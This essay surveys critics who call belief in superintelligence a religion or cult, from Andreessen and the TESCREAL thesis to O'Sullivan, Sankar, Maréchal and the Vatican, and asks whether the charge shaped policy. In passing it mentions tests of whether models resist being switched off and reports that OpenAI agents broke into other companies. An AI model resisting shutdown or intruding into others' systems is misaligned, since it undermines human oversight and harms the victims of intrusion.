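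Andreessen supported the label by arguing that AI is not alive and does not want anything, so it makes no sense to expect it to decide to kill people. He also complained that the pessimists offered no testable hypothesis. Finally, he compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers in an economist's story about Prohibition. American Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal whisky. In his view, AI regulation also has both sincere and self-interested supporters.

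His first argument does not rebut the theorists' case. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, but it will still take an undefended queen. His demand for a test was reasonable, and researchers have since partly met it, for example by checking whether models resist being switched off. The story about bootleggers is a reason to examine who gains from a proposed law, but a law can be good even if somebody profits from it.

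Four months later Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Many of its sentences begin with "We believe", as in a creed. He writes that more technology can solve every material problem, a claim at least as hard to test as the fears he had called a cult.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the manifesto with a statement by MIRI and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies the harm AI does now. They concluded that all three present AI's future as fixed, and so narrow what governments think they can do.

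Oldenburg and Papyshev's own reading of the texts partly contradicts this. They report that MIRI calls for an international effort to halt or strictly control AI, and that DAIR believes people can reshape or refuse it. Neither position makes sense if the future is fixed. They are more convincing when they show how each group's view of the danger leads to its preferred remedy. MIRI wants global controls, Andreessen wants no interference with builders, and DAIR wants affected communities to decide. They studied only one text from each camp, so their comparison may miss disagreements within each camp.

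### Are the optimists and pessimists one movement?

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think Andreessen's views and those of the people he calls a cult have common intellectual origins. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermists think protecting people in the far future is among the most important moral tasks.

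They coined the term, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In 2024 Gebru and Torres set out the full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are spending enormous sums on artificial general intelligence, and their leaders promise that it will bring utopia.
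2. The values behind this goal come largely from the seven schools, which share members, funders and a hope of surpassing human limits.
3. Those schools inherited their outlook from the British and American eugenics of the twentieth century.
4. The eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability survive among the people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.
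5. Talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid responsibility for this.
6. Researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety tests.

Some of the history is well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. There is also evidence that people from these circles helped start the race for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to one of their first major investors.

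The claim that this ancestry shows present prejudice is weaker. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, but statisticians still use their methods to detect discrimination. To show that the old attitudes survive at AI companies, a researcher would have to examine what the staff believe and how the companies' products treat different groups. A biased product alone would not prove it, because a program can learn prejudice from its training data even if its makers have none.

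A list of people who belong to several schools can also mislead. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AGI, and that 2,000 of them are transhumanists and 2,000 are effective altruists. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 400 people would still hold both, and a critic could name fifty of them without showing any connection. Useful evidence would be an overlap much larger than 400, or records showing that one group had persuaded or paid the other.

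A summary of the paper published by Globaia adds that many people who work on AI don't realize how close they are to these schools, and that not everyone associated with the schools holds all their views. These qualifications make the thesis fairer but leave more to explain. If most of the builders are not believers, the schools must influence the race mainly through founders and investors. Those people also have an ordinary reason to build AGI, because a machine that could do most office work would be worth a great deal of money.

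James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist who had called the Singularity Institute messianic, rejected the acronym in a 2023 article with Eli Sennesh. They compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that many of the ideas also have a history on the left. Ozy Brennan, who had interviewed members of offshoots of the rationalist community, objected that the acronym groups together people who disagree about a great deal.

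Optimists and pessimists share an important assumption, that AGI is possible and would change everything, but they want opposite policies, and a government still has to choose between them. MIRI wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. Gebru and Torres are closer to MIRI than to Andreessen on whether anyone should build AGI now.

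### Becker and Epstein

The science journalist Adam Becker took up a similar theme in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which criticizes what he calls "the ideology of technological salvation". He says this ideology treats every problem as one technology can solve, makes money for its promoters, and promises an escape from death and other human limits.

*What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) republishes political scientist Henry Farrell's 2025 Lawfare review of the book. Farrell compares AGI enthusiasts to the alchemists who took money from Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor, and never found the Philosopher's Stone. He thinks the enthusiasts' ideas would be a mere curiosity if they were not changing how policymakers understand national security.

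The comparison is a good warning to funders. But Rudolf also employed the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, and Kepler used Brahe's measurements to work out how the planets move. The emperor's taste for the occult didn't indicate which of his projects would succeed, so his officials would have learned more by asking each man for results.

Greg Epstein makes the comparison more gently. As the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, he looks after students who do not believe in God, and he does not use "religion" as an insult. In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he argues that technology as a whole has become a religion, with prophets, doctrines about the future and rituals such as constantly checking a phone. He wants people to reform it and decide for themselves which parts deserve their trust.

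*Artificial Religion* (Coeckelbergh, 2026) also connects ideas about AI with Western religious stories and with needs that all people have. Neither Coeckelbergh nor Epstein gives much support to critics who think the Singularity movement is peculiar. If everyone with a smartphone takes part in the religion, the movement's members differ from other people only in how enthusiastic they are.

### What people say inside AI companies

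Reporters have found plenty of religious language at AI companies. According to taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, got his colleagues to chant "Feel the AGI!" and saw himself as a kind of spiritual leader. In 2023, The Atlantic attributed the comparison to a spiritual leader to employees who worked with him. It also reported that he commissioned a wooden figure to represent an AI with bad intentions and set fire to it at a staff retreat.

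The events of November 2023 suggest that Sutskever, who had led the chanting, had few followers among the staff. He and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and within days Sutskever had signed their letter himself. Whether the employees thought Altman would serve the company's mission better or were protecting their jobs and shares, they did not side with Sutskever.

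Many AI researchers in San Francisco joke that they are "building God". *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, published in The Free Press, says nobody means it literally. The joke refers to a future system that might be able to know or do almost anything, and most of the people who tell it have no religion. This account comes from someone who knows the researchers socially and likes them. Still, people often use religious words for things they consider important but do not worship, as when a football fan calls a striker a god.

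taz also mentions Christian prayer groups at Google DeepMind, which prove even less about AI. Christians pray together in banks and hospitals too. They would be evidence for the critics only if their members had started praying to the machines.

### "Prophecy" and "doomsday cult" in 2025 and 2026

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, shifted the emphasis from belief to power in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He calls the prediction of superintelligence a prophecy that serves the people who make it. In his account, company leaders warn that AI could destroy humanity, then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. He adds that promising superintelligence within five to twenty years helps them attract investors.

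He compares the early theorists' work to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real AI systems. He acknowledges that it clarified questions about control that later proved useful. His main complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance. He wants the public to decide democratically what happens to AI, including whether anyone should build AGI.

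O'Sullivan is right that a company can profit from a frightening prediction, but his theory fits MIRI badly because MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to stop the companies he is criticising. One of his main examples of misplaced attention, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was also out of date, because President Trump had revoked it eleven months before the essay appeared.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms in a 2025 paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about the danger of extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but legislators have limited time, so a distant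 risk could still crowd out their other business.

In September 2026, two people with opposite politics called the AI industry a cult within two days of each other. On 16 September, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Fox News that effective altruism dominated the AI laboratories. He called it a "doomsday cult" that had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, with no basis in technical reality.

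In *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), the conservative website Townhall used the interview to argue against broad regulation. It recommended narrow safeguards against problems such as fraud and deepfakes, and said existing laws already cover many of them.

Sankar's date is roughly correct for the Singularity Institute, but a warning isn't false just because it came early. By the time he spoke, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, so worries about losing control of AI had some technical basis. Palantir also sells AI, and Sankar has as much to gain from keeping people calm about it as other companies have from impressing them with its power.

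The next day, in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), the technology policy writer Nathalie Maréchal used the word "cult" for the billionaires who want to build superintelligence. She thinks they hope to replace human workers and democratic government. She once considered their ideas too silly to argue with, but changed her mind because the "kooks are now in power". She argues that policy specialists should name the ideology and oppose it. In May, in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), she had already told them to stop acting as if this were business as usual.

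Maréchal is right that a belief can matter politically even if it is absurd. But she describes AGI as a sentient being that knows everything and can do anything, and many of its builders claim far less. Altman defined it for the US Senate as a system that can handle complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A politician prepared to argue with worshippers of an all-knowing machine would have little to say to someone who only expects software to do most office jobs.

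| Who makes the charge | Whom they accuse | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen (2023) | People who fear AI | Companies free to build AI quickly |
| Gebru and Torres (2024) | The schools of thought behind AGI, hopeful or fearful | Systems for defined tasks that engineers can test |
| O’Sullivan (2025) | Companies that predict superintelligence | Democratic control and attention to present harms |
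| Sankar (2026) | Effective altruists at AI laboratories | AI that creates jobs and prosperity |
| Maréchal (2026) | Billionaires who want superintelligence | Open opposition to their ideology |

These critics often disagree about what to do about AI, because calling a belief religious does not imply any particular policy. Each of them bases a policy on some other premise, usually about who has too much power or which harms are real, and an official would need to examine those premises.

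### How religious people and institutions have responded

Some powerful people in technology now use religious language in earnest. *Conjuring the End* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a story of destruction and rebirth that members of the technology elite have been telling for almost a decade. One example is a newspaper article in which Peter Thiel praised *apokálypsis*, the Greek word for an unveiling. Thiel is a Christian and was once the best-known donor to Yudkowsky's Institute. In private lectures in 2025, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, such as Yudkowsky.

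Other conservatives think the industry is hostile to religion. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports one such criticism made to Sankar, who works in the industry but accuses its laboratories of being a religion. At a conference in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told him that the AI industry consisted of secular "transhumanists" who saw humanity as a mere "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

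The same article describes an attempt to win believers over. Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur, thinks technology companies need what theologians call an apologetic, a reasoned defence of a faith for people outside it. He fears the public will otherwise see AI only as something that wastes water and cheats the elderly. In a Pew survey, more than half of Americans said AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

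The Vatican has applied the idea of false religion literally. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, two of its departments warned that anyone who puts a human invention in God's place commits idolatry and ends up worshipping humanity. A Catholic can accept that warning whether or not superintelligence is possible, because it concerns what people should worship.

The note also gives advice on work, education and war that does not depend on comparing AI with a god. Likewise, Front Porch Republic's *A Much-Needed Reaction to The Dark Enlightenment* (2026) welcomed a recent papal encyclical for emphasising human dignity and obligations to the community. The article contrasted these values with the "dark enlightenment", a movement that wants to restore social hierarchy and is popular with some technology investors.

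### Has the charge changed any policy?

In May 2025 Altman and other executives testified to a US Senate committee about competition with China. A reporter for The New Republic heard "quasi-religious generalizations" about AI's future and was surprised that no senator asked what AGI was. Altman conceded in his written testimony that the term is "weakly defined", according to the reporter's article, *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support*. The reporter was right that the hearing had a gap, which a senator could have filled by asking for a definition and a way to measure progress.

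European critics have mostly used the language of science. After Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated industry forecasts about AGI, more than 200 scientists and scholars sent a letter asking her to retract them. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter attributed such claims to financial interests, "not rigorous science". They also found that the Commission predicted in its plan for AI that the next models would bring a leap towards AGI.

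That prediction shows an official body adopting the industry's expectations, but it is harder to say what spending resulted. Shrishak and Birhane mention a project to use generative AI inside the Commission, at about €7 million over three years, but the Commission might have funded that without expecting superintelligence. The prediction is more likely to have influenced the plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity, since planners who expected AI to stay much as it is might have chosen a smaller increase.

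American lawmakers had reasons other than the charge of religion for declining to regulate or tax the AI industry in 2026. They feared harming innovation and falling behind China, according to Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*. The charge also didn't keep everyone away from the theorists. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI in 2026, according to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which treats the warnings of MIRI's founder as a "prophecy" convenient for AI companies.

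None of these episodes shows an official changing a decision because someone had called belief in superintelligence a religion. The charge may have had an unrecorded influence, for example if a minister's adviser threw away a briefing because it sounded religious. Researchers could look for this by interviewing officials or by showing them the same warning with and without apocalyptic language.

### What the label reveals and what it hides

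The comparison with religion is most useful when it helps a critic find an assumption that believers have stopped noticing. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives a good example from the early work of Bostrom, who counted humanity's failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential disaster. On that definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a million years without much new technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. A person can reject that view of humanity's purpose and still want to prevent extinction.

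But critics who expect to find a faith may also read less carefully. Grba claims that Bostrom never explained how a superintelligence might arise, but Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to the question, covering routes including AI, brain copying and biological enhancement. O'Sullivan made the opposite complaint, that Bostrom classified the routes so neatly that speculation looked like science.

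A similar mistake is to treat a forecast as religious and therefore not check it. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn calls Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 a religious vision rather than an economic prediction. He has good reason to be suspicious, since Musk sells the technology that is supposed to make money unnecessary. But the prediction has a date, and it will be wrong if people still need money to buy food in 2036.

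In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once worked at MIRI, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists had hardly asked where such claims came from. The criticism was fair, because an expert's estimate is of little use without the reasoning behind it. The article also argued that the real counter-argument was about framing, not probabilities. But people still need to know whether the estimate is right, even if those spreading it have something to gain.

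Thelot took the dismissal furthest. After comparing fears of AI with older stories about the end of the world, he concluded that the warnings were "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxiety. His reasoning could be used just as well to dismiss a true warning. The nuclear missiles of the 1980s were real, and people who feared nuclear war also described fire from the sky and the end of civilisation.
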